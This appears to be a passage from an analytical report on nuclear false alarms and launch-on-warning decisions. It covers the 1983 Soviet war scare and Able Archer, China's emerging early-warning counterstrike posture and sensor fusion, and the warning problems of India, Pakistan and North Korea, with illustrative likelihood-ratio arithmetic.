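The process did not need a computer. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which frightened leaders demanded more reports and the reports frightened them further. It began when headquarters, already worried, told its stations to search for signs of an attack. The stations had so many signs to check that they were bound to find some. Officers lost nothing by reporting weak ones, and headquarters took these reports as confirmation, although its own demands had produced them. An attack then seemed more likely, so headquarters needed less evidence to believe the next sign.

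The earlier decision rule shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the leaders of a country with a fragile arsenal think the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. With the losses used before, they should launch only on a signal with a likelihood ratio of at least 1,665. Then they receive five intelligence reports and treat each as twice as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. The apparent chance of an attack rises to about 3%, and the likelihood ratio they need falls to 52. An alarm from the single hypothetical sensor, which has a ratio of 95, would now meet the threshold, though it would have fallen far short before the reports.

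If the officers would have sent those five reports whether or not an attack was planned, the reports don't change the chance of an attack, which is still 1 in 1,000. Unlike the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, this process can continue even if the other side never reacts.

### Able Archer as a test

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's version used new procedures and simulated moving NATO's forces through several stages from normal readiness to a general alert. Warsaw Pact planners had long assumed in their exercises that a real NATO attack would begin under cover of a training manoeuvre. If RYaN had primed Soviet leaders to see an attack, they would have been especially likely to see one during Able Archer.

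Some Soviet forces did react. According to the Board, air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. They stopped almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow ordered KGB stations in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

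The Board concluded that in 1983 the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It was more cautious about the exercise itself. It had no doubt that the Soviets were worried, but called the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge" and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. It also thought luck had helped. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, did not know what the Soviet alert might mean when he advised against raising American readiness in response. If the United States had raised its readiness, the KGB would have had much stronger evidence of a planned attack than signs such as blood drives.

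American analysts had reached the opposite conclusion in May 1984. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), a formal estimate by the intelligence agencies, held that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Its main argument was that leaders who expected an attack would have alerted far more than a few air units.

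That argument has a weakness, because analysts assumed, according to the Board, that Soviet units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness. A lack of reports about a unit nobody can observe is no more evidence of calm than a lack of warnings from a dead satellite. The analysts also admitted that they had too little information about what Soviet leaders were thinking. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent President Reagan a different view, pointing out that some Soviet precautions were expensive, which made the fear behind them look more genuine. That spring, for instance, the Politburo had decided not to lend army trucks for the harvest, for the first time since 1968.

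The Board objected mainly that the estimate offered a single conclusion. It wanted analysts to weigh each explanation by how likely it was and by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The rule for launching follows the same reasoning. Taking a Soviet bluff seriously would do little harm, but mistaking real fear for a bluff might lead Washington to hold a provocative exercise while Soviet leaders feared an attack. So even if the estimate was right about Soviet leaders, it could still have been a poor guide to policy.

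### Whether Soviet leaders feared the exercise

Miles argues that the estimate was right. East German officers knew the outline of Able Archer in advance and reported that its nuclear stage did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A Czechoslovak report covered the exercise in little more than a page. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Miles also says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have been most alert. The Board's dates are a day or two later, so this point is less certain.

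Several senior Soviet officials later denied that there had been a scare, though their denials deserve some caution. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but the Board reported that he had called it "imminent" in 1984. KGB archives remain largely closed, and East German files can show only what Moscow's allies knew.

The National Security Archive called the Board's report the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real. But The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) points out that the Board worked without original Soviet documents or interviews with Soviet officials. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, sides with Miles and warns against relying on American archives to learn what foreign leaders thought.

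Miles has the better case on the exercise itself. Soviet leaders may well have feared an attack at some point in these years, but little suggests that they thought Able Archer was one. They also had much better evidence than RYaN could provide. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers were listening to the circuits that would carry a real order to release nuclear weapons. They could check a frightening sign against more direct evidence, as Petrov had done six weeks earlier when he compared the computer's alarm with the satellite's picture.

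This makes Able Archer a fairly mild test. Torigian asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983, and whether a different crisis might have ended worse. Soviet intelligence had watched similar exercises every year. If American forces had suddenly gone on alert, and the Soviets had no script to read beforehand and no well-placed spy, their leaders would have depended more on the sort of reports coming from London.

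### When nobody believes the next alarm

Repeated false alarms can also make people take warnings less seriously. By mid-1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that the orders about RYaN were becoming a ritual. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, who replied with an expletive. The mood in Moscow had also changed more widely, and the Board thought the most important reason was probably that the attack, expected for more than two years, had not come.

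The London officers welcomed RYaN's decline because it reduced the risk of misreading American actions. But the decline also made the Soviet Union more likely to miss a real attack. A real sign of war would have arrived in the same kind of cable as the reports on blood donors, and readers who had learned to ignore those cables might have ignored it too. No attack had tested this by the time the Soviet Union ended the programme in 1991.

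At a meeting recorded in the CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report*, participants compared the Soviet talk of war with campaigns in the 1920s, the late 1940s and the early 1950s, when they believed Moscow had used the theme mainly to manipulate people. They concluded that Soviet leaders were worried about the long-term effects of the American military build-up but did not fear a war. One participant disagreed strongly. If the fear was even partly real, American analysts may have overlooked it because of their experience with the earlier campaigns.

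## China: from riding out an attack to launching on warning

For most of its history as a nuclear power, China could not have launched on warning, because it could not detect an attack in time and kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, describes the traditional Chinese view that a country able to retaliate after an attack does not need early warning. Chinese military writers began to move away from that view a little over a decade ago, and the Pentagon now reports that China has satellites, radars and silos for a much faster response.

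China's arsenal has grown at the same time, from about 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates. China appears to be preparing to wait less before retaliating, even though a larger arsenal should be harder to destroy and so make it more willing to wait.

### A force too slow to launch by mistake

Before the build-up, China stored most of its warheads at Baoji, in the centre of the country, sometimes hundreds of miles from the missile bases. To prepare for war, it would have had to alert the storage units, take out the warheads and send them by truck, according to the blog post *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024). Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security estimates that this would have delayed retaliation by hours, or possibly days.

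A false alarm could hardly have caused such a force to launch, because by the time the trucks arrived, it would have been obvious whether any warheads had exploded. China's *M* in the decision rule was therefore zero.

China relied on hiding its weapons instead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, point out that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation from launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. They also expect that a nuclear attack would follow a period of tension or conventional war, which would give China time to fit warheads to missiles. The force therefore depended much more on strategic warning than on tactical warning. China planned to ride out an attack before retaliating, even though a surprise attack in peacetime, or one that caught the launchers on the road, might have left it with very little.

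Analysts describe six stages from everyday readiness to a Chinese launch. Bases first speed up their preparations, then move to maximum readiness. Their commanders then receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives. The Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces, sends a preparatory order with times and instructions, and the launch order comes last. Each stage gives leaders another chance to discover that an alarm was false, but an adversary might also notice the preparations. The United States keeps its missiles ready partly to avoid having to raise their alert level in a crisis.

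### What the Pentagon reported in December 2025

American officials call the new Chinese posture "early warning counterstrike" and treat it as a form of launch on warning. The US Department of Defense (2025) describes China's progress towards it in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, which it prepares for Congress each year, and *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) picks out the main figures. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can probably detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away. China has also probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. In December 2024 its forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training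 centre.

These times are close to those in Blair's American timetable. If an ICBM took 30 minutes to arrive, Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes left to check the warning, decide, and launch their missiles from the silos. Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes, thinks this would leave only "a couple of minutes" for deliberation. A missile from an American submarine in the western Pacific would allow even less time.

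In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) judge that China has everything it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one yet. The table lists the three elements they identify, with evidence from the other sources.

| What launching on warning needs | Evidence that China has it | Reason for doubt |
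|---|---|---|
| Sensors that can detect and track an attack | Infrared satellites and large radars | Estimates range from three to five satellites, and China says they are for communications |
| Forces that can fire at short notice | More than 100 loaded silos; rapid launches in December 2024 | Nearly all warheads are probably still in storage |
| A command system that can decide and send orders quickly | China describes its command as highly centralised and "lean and efficient" | Nobody outside knows how leaders would check a warning |

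The silos are the most disputed part of the evidence. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they accept that they could have missed it. Their own estimate of about 620 warheads does not show whether the silos are loaded, because they can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. A loaded silo may also contain a missile without a warhead. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, although the Pentagon thinks China has probably repaired them since.

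American forecasts about China have also been badly wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was only in the low 200s.

The best evidence of a change in training is an exercise in November 2021. Commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot. The published account does not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. A unit with conventional missiles would have the same reason to fire before it lost them, so the exercise is only weak evidence about nuclear plans.

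According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon considers the loaded silos "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike. Kristensen and colleagues find it just as likely that China wants to be able to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without necessarily doing so on warning. The satellites and radars might also serve a future missile defence system. The evidence is strong that China is acquiring the option to launch on warning, but much weaker that its leaders have decided to use it.

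### The pledge not to strike first

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) repeats that promise "at any time and under any circumstances". It also lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but notes that it offers little explanation for China's nuclear build-up.

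Chinese officials and military writers have disagreed about whether launching on warning would break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Sciences, the armed forces' main research institute, describes launching before enemy warheads explode, after "truly ascertaining" that the enemy has fired nuclear missiles. It presents this as consistent with the promise. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, disagreed and called on every nuclear state to give up launch on warning.

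The textbook's argument holds only if the warning is true. If China launched on a false warning, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever its leaders believed.

Even a correct detection may not show whether a missile is carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Cheng lists mistaking a conventional strike for a nuclear one among the dangers of the new posture. The three new silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, which removes one possible source of confusion. Chinese officials have also said in private that they might respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hit their nuclear forces, so the no-first-use pledge may be less absolute than its wording.

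The 2020 edition of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy* omits early warning counterstrike but calls for high alert and a rapid launch once an order arrives. Cheng infers that China wants greater readiness without committing itself to firing before impact. A simpler explanation for the omission may be that this edition had different authors, since Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, give its publisher as National Defense University Press.

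China's latest formal description of its nuclear policy still suggests that it would ride out an attack before retaliating. In a report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026, the government promised a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". Most readers would take this to mean that warheads had landed, but the wording could also allow China to launch while they are still in flight.

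### The fear of missing an attack

The best-known evidence that Chinese experts worry more about missed attacks is *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), by Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy. The paper reports a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on military uses of AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom, it found that the writers were concerned mainly with preventing false negatives, unlike American military analysts. The American literature on nuclear warning has given much more attention to false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980.

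The Chinese concern made sense for the force China had at the time. It had far fewer warheads than the United States and had promised not to strike first, so its deterrent depended on what survived an attack. Its warning system was also much more limited than it is now, and a country with few sensors is far more likely to miss an attack than to receive a convincing false report of one.

With 904 writings in the collection, a few eccentric authors are unlikely to explain the pattern, but most of the writings were not about nuclear warning. Saalman describes them as working methodically through ways to improve existing military equipment, and her partial list of the institutions behind them includes an academy for armoured forces, a naval aviation institute and a fibre-optics laboratory. An engineer who wants a tank's sensors to miss fewer targets is not necessarily expressing a view about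 nuclear war.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets Chinese engineers against American analysts, and engineers everywhere spend much of their time helping sensors detect targets. A fairer test would compare Chinese radar papers with American ones. If American engineers also wrote mainly about missed targets, the difference would be between professions, and the count would be almost worthless as evidence about the two countries.

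It is even harder to learn from these papers what China's leaders think. Cheng cites Tong Zhao, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who doubts whether nuclear experts influence decisions under Xi's centralised rule. Another analyst, Gregory Kulacki, warns that military texts do not necessarily reflect leaders' views. But the state restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons, so an argument's publication suggests that the leadership at least tolerates it.

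A country that wants to miss fewer attacks may also lower its sensors' threshold without changing its launch threshold. For example, Richter and Tom describe Chinese researchers who want to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which are easy to miss because they give off much less heat than a ballistic missile. The aim seems to be to shoot these down, since the researchers' papers describe the work as part of air and missile defence and do not connect it with a nuclear counterstrike.

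Saalman's study is therefore good evidence about what many Chinese military engineers were trying to improve in 2018, but weak evidence about how sure Xi would want to be before launching.

Saalman's later survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), gives a more mixed picture. It uses official documents, technical journals and media reports. Some of the Chinese experts she cites hope AI will make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Others fear that nobody will be able to explain an AI system's conclusions in an emergency, or that AI will lead to accidental nuclear use. Saalman also points out that these Chinese analyses draw on Western writing, so some of their concern about false alarms may have come from abroad.

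### When two sensors produce one verdict

China now has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require both to detect an attack before it launched its own missiles, as the United States does. Richter and Tom think it probably has no such rule. They argue that Chinese researchers have put more effort into sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into a single assessment, often using machine learning.

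Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if a sensor fails. It can also detect an attack sooner, because two faint signals may be convincing together when neither would be enough alone. In one study, researchers associated with China's missile test complex at Korla, in the far west, used fusion to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically.

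The disadvantage is that the final score can hide a disagreement between the sensors. The invented figures below show two events with the same fused likelihood ratio, which is the satellite's ratio multiplied by the radar's. In both events, a real missile would already be high enough for the radar to detect.

| Event | Satellite's likelihood ratio | Radar's likelihood ratio | Fused ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
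| Only the satellite indicates an attack | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Both sensors indicate an attack | 25 | 20 | 500 |

In the top row, the satellite has a very strong signal, but the radar has found nothing, which counts against an attack. An officer who saw only the fused ratio of 500 could not tell this event from the one below it. A rule requiring both sensors to indicate an attack would reject the satellite's signal, however strong.

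If every number in the table were correct, the fused score would be the better guide, because the two events would be equally strong evidence of an attack and a rule that treated them differently would discard information. But the ratio of 10,000 is correct only if the designers thought of everything harmless that could look like a missile. The designers of the Soviet satellites had not allowed for the sunlight that caused the false alarm of September 1983.

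Suppose a similar oversight means the satellite's signal really has a ratio of only 100, so the fused ratio should be 5. In a crisis where an attack already had a 1 in 100 chance, officials would put the probability at about 83% when it was really about 5%. In the bottom row, a mistake about the satellite could do much less damage, because the radar would still provide a ratio of 20 even if the satellite's signal were worthless, with a ratio of 1. Requiring agreement limits the error from overrating one sensor, but it also means missing some attacks, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

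A country can use fusion and still require independent confirmation. Its officers could treat the fused score as advice and check each sensor's detections separately, or its engineers could build one algorithm for the satellites and another for the radars. Richter and Tom acknowledge that either arrangement would be a sign of dual phenomenology, but they worry that with missiles on the way, operators might settle for a single high-confidence assessment. Soviet designers did something similar when they removed the satellite picture that had helped Petrov doubt his computer.

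Richter and Tom also see signs that the Chinese military values speed over checks. The 2020 textbook emphasises rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. More recently, a Chinese military university praised the head of a research office in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. The praise did not concern sensors, so it shows an institutional preference for speed more than a rule about warning.

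The argument that China has no confirmation rule rests largely on the absence of one from public writings. That is weak evidence, because the military would probably keep such a rule secret and would be unlikely to announce it in an engineering journal. Richter and Tom acknowledge that nobody can judge this with high confidence. They write in their summary that China "likely lacks" such safeguards, but in their conclusion they make the more modest and more defensible claim that China does not seem to be pursuing them as a strategic priority.

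### Chinese work on false alarms

In 2019 and 2020, researchers from China's Air Force Early Warning Academy published studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. These papers suggest that Chinese engineers care about false alarms as well as missed attacks.

A 2021 paper proposed a way for surveillance systems to combine several scans. After a possible detection, the system predicts where a real target should appear next and checks whether something appears there. If random noise had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in the right place each time, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three checks in a row. The extra scans take time and would not rule out a false signal that moved like a missile, but they could reduce false alarms without a second kind of sensor.

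In 2021 an expert argued in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, against automated nuclear retaliation, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if every major power raised its readiness. Zhou was criticising American policy, but Richter and Tom think he was indirectly criticising China's too. They think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, and Xi has publicly agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

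Chinese experts disagree about how much AI would help. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes hopes that AI could sort real warnings from false ones quickly enough to give leaders more time. Sceptics say there is too little good data to train such a system. They also fear that an adversary who knew how the system weighed information could feed it misleading signs or hide real ones, either to conceal an attack or to create the appearance of one.

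Richter and Tom interpret the technical papers as a sign that China prefers engineering solutions over political safeguards that might slow a response. That may be right, but engineers would publish engineering papers whichever approach China preferred. Better sensors would be valuable in any case, but leaders may be more likely to believe a false alarm from a system they trust, as Podvig argued about Russia.

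### A larger arsenal and a faster launch

Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival and less likely to overreact. The decision rule supports this if nothing else changes, but China has also been gaining the ability to launch early.

Suppose *M* would have been 60 for the old force if it could have fired in time. It could not, so *M* was zero and China's leaders had to wait. Now suppose that China can launch on warning and that its larger arsenal halves the loss from waiting, to 30. If *F* is 100, its leader should launch when the probability of a real attack is above 100/130, or about 0.77. If the old force had been able to launch early, the threshold would have been only about 0.63. The larger arsenal has made China more patient than it would be if it had added only the new satellites, but China is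 still less patient than it was before it had them.

An attacker can also find many of the new weapons. China has built 320 silos in three northern fields, and researchers can count them on commercial satellite images. Like American silos, these give their owner a reason to launch quickly, even if other missiles are safe in tunnels or at sea.

A larger arsenal may not help much either, since deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, as Wohlstetter argued. If 30% of a force of 200 warheads would survive, China would have 60 left. If better American surveillance and weapons cut that share to 10%, China would need 600 warheads to have the same 60 left. According to ICS's *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, American advances in precision strike, missile defence and surveillance threaten the credibility of China's deterrent and might lead China to launch on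 warning.

AI adds to this fear. Chinese scholars cited in Saalman's survey argue that AI could make retaliation less credible by improving the search for mobile launchers, even if a perfect first strike remained impossible. Other Chinese experts think the danger is overstated, because drones would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or to destroy hardened silos. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI might push a nuclear state towards launch on warning. This could happen even if the technology did not yet work.

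China may also be copying its rivals. The United States and Russia both have silo missiles and warning systems that let them launch before an attack lands, and both insist that this is stabilising. Kristensen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that China wants similar protection. Cheng adds that the United States would be less confident of disarming China in a first strike if Chinese missiles might leave their silos before they were hit. As with the American option, China's ability to launch on warning could deter an attack even if its leaders never intended to use it.

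Xi's distrust of the armed forces works against a move to launching on warning. Since 2023 the Central Military Commission has lost several senior members to corruption investigations, and Xi has repeatedly replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force. Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make it unlikely that the military would receive warheads in normal times. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to let anyone else order a launch. If only Xi could give the order, a nervous commander couldn't fire on a false alarm, but Xi would have to decide alone within a few minutes. Zhao (2025), in *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy*, warns that launching under attack would put more pressure on Chinese leaders and make them more likely to misread a threat.

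Keeping warheads on silo missiles in peacetime would be a clearer sign of a shift to launching on warning than adding satellites or silos. SIPRI estimated in 2024 that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles. As long as the rest remain in storage, a false alarm in peacetime could lead to the launch of only a small part of the arsenal. In a crisis, China would probably fit many more and lose this protection when its leaders were most inclined to believe a warning.

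## India, Pakistan and North Korea: small arsenals with minutes of warning

India, Pakistan and North Korea have small arsenals and enemies next door, so they should fear a missed attack most. But *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) found that only the United States and Russia had the equipment and procedures to launch on warning, which means ordering a nuclear counterstrike before incoming warheads explode, though China might be moving toward that capability.

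Under the decision rule, *M* is zero for a country that cannot launch in time, so a false report of missiles in flight should not lead any of these three states to fire. Their fear of a missed attack should instead affect their preparations, such as where they keep their warheads and who may order a launch.

### How much warning each state would have

An ideal ballistic missile fired at the most efficient angle would take about six minutes to cover the roughly 700 km between Delhi and Islamabad, and a little over three to cover the 200 km between Pyongyang and Seoul. The flight time is the square root of twice the range divided by the acceleration of gravity. Real flights take somewhat longer because this formula leaves out air resistance and the time the missile spends accelerating. In Blair's American timetable, staff would still be trying to connect the president with advisers after six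 minutes.

An ICBM launched from the United States would take about half an hour to reach North Korea, but weapons based closer would arrive much sooner. The table's arsenal figures come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, and its account of the sensors comes from Acton.

| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2026 | About 190 | About 170 | About 60, with material for at least 90 |
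| Readiness | Most warheads probably apart from launchers; perhaps a few on one submarine | No known warheads on high alert | No known warheads on high alert |
| Weapons at sea | Three ballistic missile submarines | Still in development and testing | A diesel-electric missile submarine, unveiled in 2023 |
| Sensors | Good air-defence radars; fairly sophisticated surveillance that relies partly on drones | Good air-defence radars; trouble finding Indian missiles once they disperse | Air-defence radars that can detect American aircraft nearby |

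India has the least fragile arsenal of the three. It reportedly commissioned its third ballistic missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, in April 2026, although the government has not announced it. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls three working submarines a crucial threshold for round-the-clock patrols.

Submarines make it safer for India to absorb an attack before retaliating, but they also weaken a safeguard against false alarms. Analysts have long assumed that India stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which would delay a launch long enough to expose most false alarms. India's World points out that a submarine cannot keep them apart, because a boat that had to surface in a crisis to assemble its weapons could not guarantee retaliation. Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun to put a few warheads on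 one submarine for occasional patrols. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power think tank, urges caution about such estimates.

### The accidental BrahMos launch of 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and the crash damaged property but killed nobody.

Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan* gives the launch site as Sirsa, about 200 km away in northern India. Pakistan's military described the flight to journalists the next day. CASS's *The missile incident and Indian misinformation* reports the military's account that air defence units tracked the missile from its launch. It flew 70 to 80 km inside India, turned suddenly north-west, and travelled another 124 km inside Pakistan at 40,000 feet and up to three times the speed of sound. At top speed it would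 have been in the air for about four minutes, including a little over two in Pakistani airspace.

Pakistan could hardly have chosen a nuclear response in that time, let alone carried one out. EurAsian Times points out that Pakistan did not intercept the missile, despite claiming to have tracked it. Once the missile had landed without exploding, the most urgent question was settled. Fairly calm relations also made restraint easier, as did the fact that the missile had hit no military target. A single missile is poor evidence of a nuclear attack, and even five had seemed too few to Petrov to be a real one.

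Pakistan did take precautions, reportedly grounding all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and putting front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. Its threshold for precautions was evidently much lower than its threshold for retaliation. In a crisis, though, India might have mistaken those precautions for preparations to attack.

Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the military hotline, and India's first public statement came two days after the launch. In that statement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August an Indian inquiry blamed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). In 2024 the air force told a court in Delhi that someone had left the missile's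 "combat connectors" attached while a convoy was moving loaded missiles, according to Ul Hassan's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (2024).

Some Pakistani writers reject India's account. Kazmi rules out a true accident and argues that the launch was either careless or deliberate. The changing explanations justify some suspicion, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as an accident, because India's own inquiry also found carelessness.

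Pakistan was right that a missile was coming, just as Russian radar operators had been right in 1995 that a rocket had been launched from Norway. Better radar would therefore not have prevented this alarm. Pakistan did not know what India intended, which India could have explained by telephone.

### Mistaking one warhead for another

Pakistani officers also had to guess what the missile was carrying. Kazmi and EurAsian Times describe the BrahMos as nuclear-capable, but Acton reports that India had not officially given it a nuclear role and that American air force intelligence considered it purely conventional.

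Acton calls this problem warhead ambiguity. Even a country that detected every missile could mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, or the reverse. Acton calls these errors false positives and false negatives too, but they concern what a weapon is carrying, not whether an attack is happening. Their effects depend on whether they occur before or after launch.

| | Conventional weapon mistaken for nuclear | Nuclear weapon mistaken for conventional |
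|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A government thinks its enemy is threatening or preparing a nuclear strike, and may raise its own alert | A government overlooks a nuclear threat, or attacks nuclear missiles that it thinks are conventional |
| After launch | A government that can launch in time might retaliate with nuclear weapons | The mistake adds little danger, because the nuclear explosion will happen anyway |

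Most of the debate has been about conventional missiles that look nuclear in flight. Acton thinks mistaking conventional weapons for nuclear ones before launch is probably more dangerous, partly because the mistake can last for weeks. A leader with only minutes to decide can do little except wait or fire, and would probably wait. A leader with weeks could alert forces or order a conventional strike, and is more likely to act because these steps seem less extreme. Mistakes about missiles in flight also matter only if a state can retaliate before they land, but any nuclear-armed state could make a mistake before launch, because all of them have some ability to watch their enemies' aircraft and launchers.

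The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 produced both kinds of mistake. The Soviet Union had sent Cuba about 80 coastal defence cruise missiles and nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence found the missiles but judged them conventional, so invasion planners seriously underestimated the defences. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assumed, without clear evidence, that Soviet MiG-21 fighters in Cuba had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy correctly doubted this. Acton thinks most leaders would assume the worst, as McNamara did, because it seems prudent.

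In 2017, North Korea described exercises by American B-1B bombers as practice for a surprise nuclear strike, although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994. North Korea may have mistaken a conventional bomber for a nuclear one, but it is unclear whether its officials believed what they said.

India and Pakistan both have aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Pakistani officials have stated or implied that at least four of their ballistic missiles can do so. A former officer in the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces has suggested that one of the four, the Abdali, carries only conventional weapons and that Pakistan may be encouraging the confusion. Pakistan's limited surveillance offers some protection, since Pakistan cannot misidentify Indian missiles that it cannot find. Better surveillance could help Pakistan notice preparations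 for an attack, but could also give it more chances to misread what it sees.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades. India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that, in Kristensen and Korda's assessment, have nuclear missions. Pakistan could have mistaken the strikes for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal, but both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

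The outcome is good evidence that an attack on a base with a nuclear role need not lead to nuclear war. But the fighting lasted only four days, and Kristensen and Korda still consider rapid escalation a serious danger. In a longer war, Pakistan might lose launchers every day and have more reason to think that India was trying to disarm it.

### North Korea's automatic retaliation

North Korea's leaders have reason to fear that an attack would kill Kim Jong Un before he could order retaliation. South Korea plans for such an attack as part of its "three-axis" system, which APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine* describes as combining pre-emptive strikes, missile defence, and strikes on the North Korean leadership and important military sites.

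In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, however, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the provision is meant to deter an attack on the leadership by showing that such an attack would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

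This differs from launch on warning because the trigger is danger to the command system, not the detection of missiles in flight. The strike could come after enemy weapons had landed, even if none were nuclear. The Soviet Perimetr system, by contrast, was designed to act only after nuclear explosions.

North Korea's rule makes it less likely that killing Kim would prevent retaliation, but it also makes a different false alarm possible, in which officers lose contact with Kim and wrongly conclude that an enemy has attacked him. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers lose contact in 95% of attacks on the leadership, but also on 20% of wartime days without one, because bombing has cut the communication lines. The loss of contact then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so officers who had put the chance of an attack on the leadership at 10% should raise it to about 35%. That is well below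 the 63% that even a country with a fragile arsenal needed before launching in the earlier example.

"Automatically" could mean that officers, rather than a computer, would fire the weapons under standing orders. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that giving lower commanders launch authority in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

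38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes a balancing act for Kim, who wants weapons his forces can use in a war but runs a highly personal system of government.

The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first. The Korea Economic Institute's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* argues that these weapons had previously been a last resort, and that the law opened the way to using them in a conventional war. If a country cannot launch in the few minutes before an incoming missile lands, it has to strike first to use the weapons that an attack would destroy. It would then depend on strategic warning, and could make the same mistakes as the KGB officers who searched for signs of an American attack.

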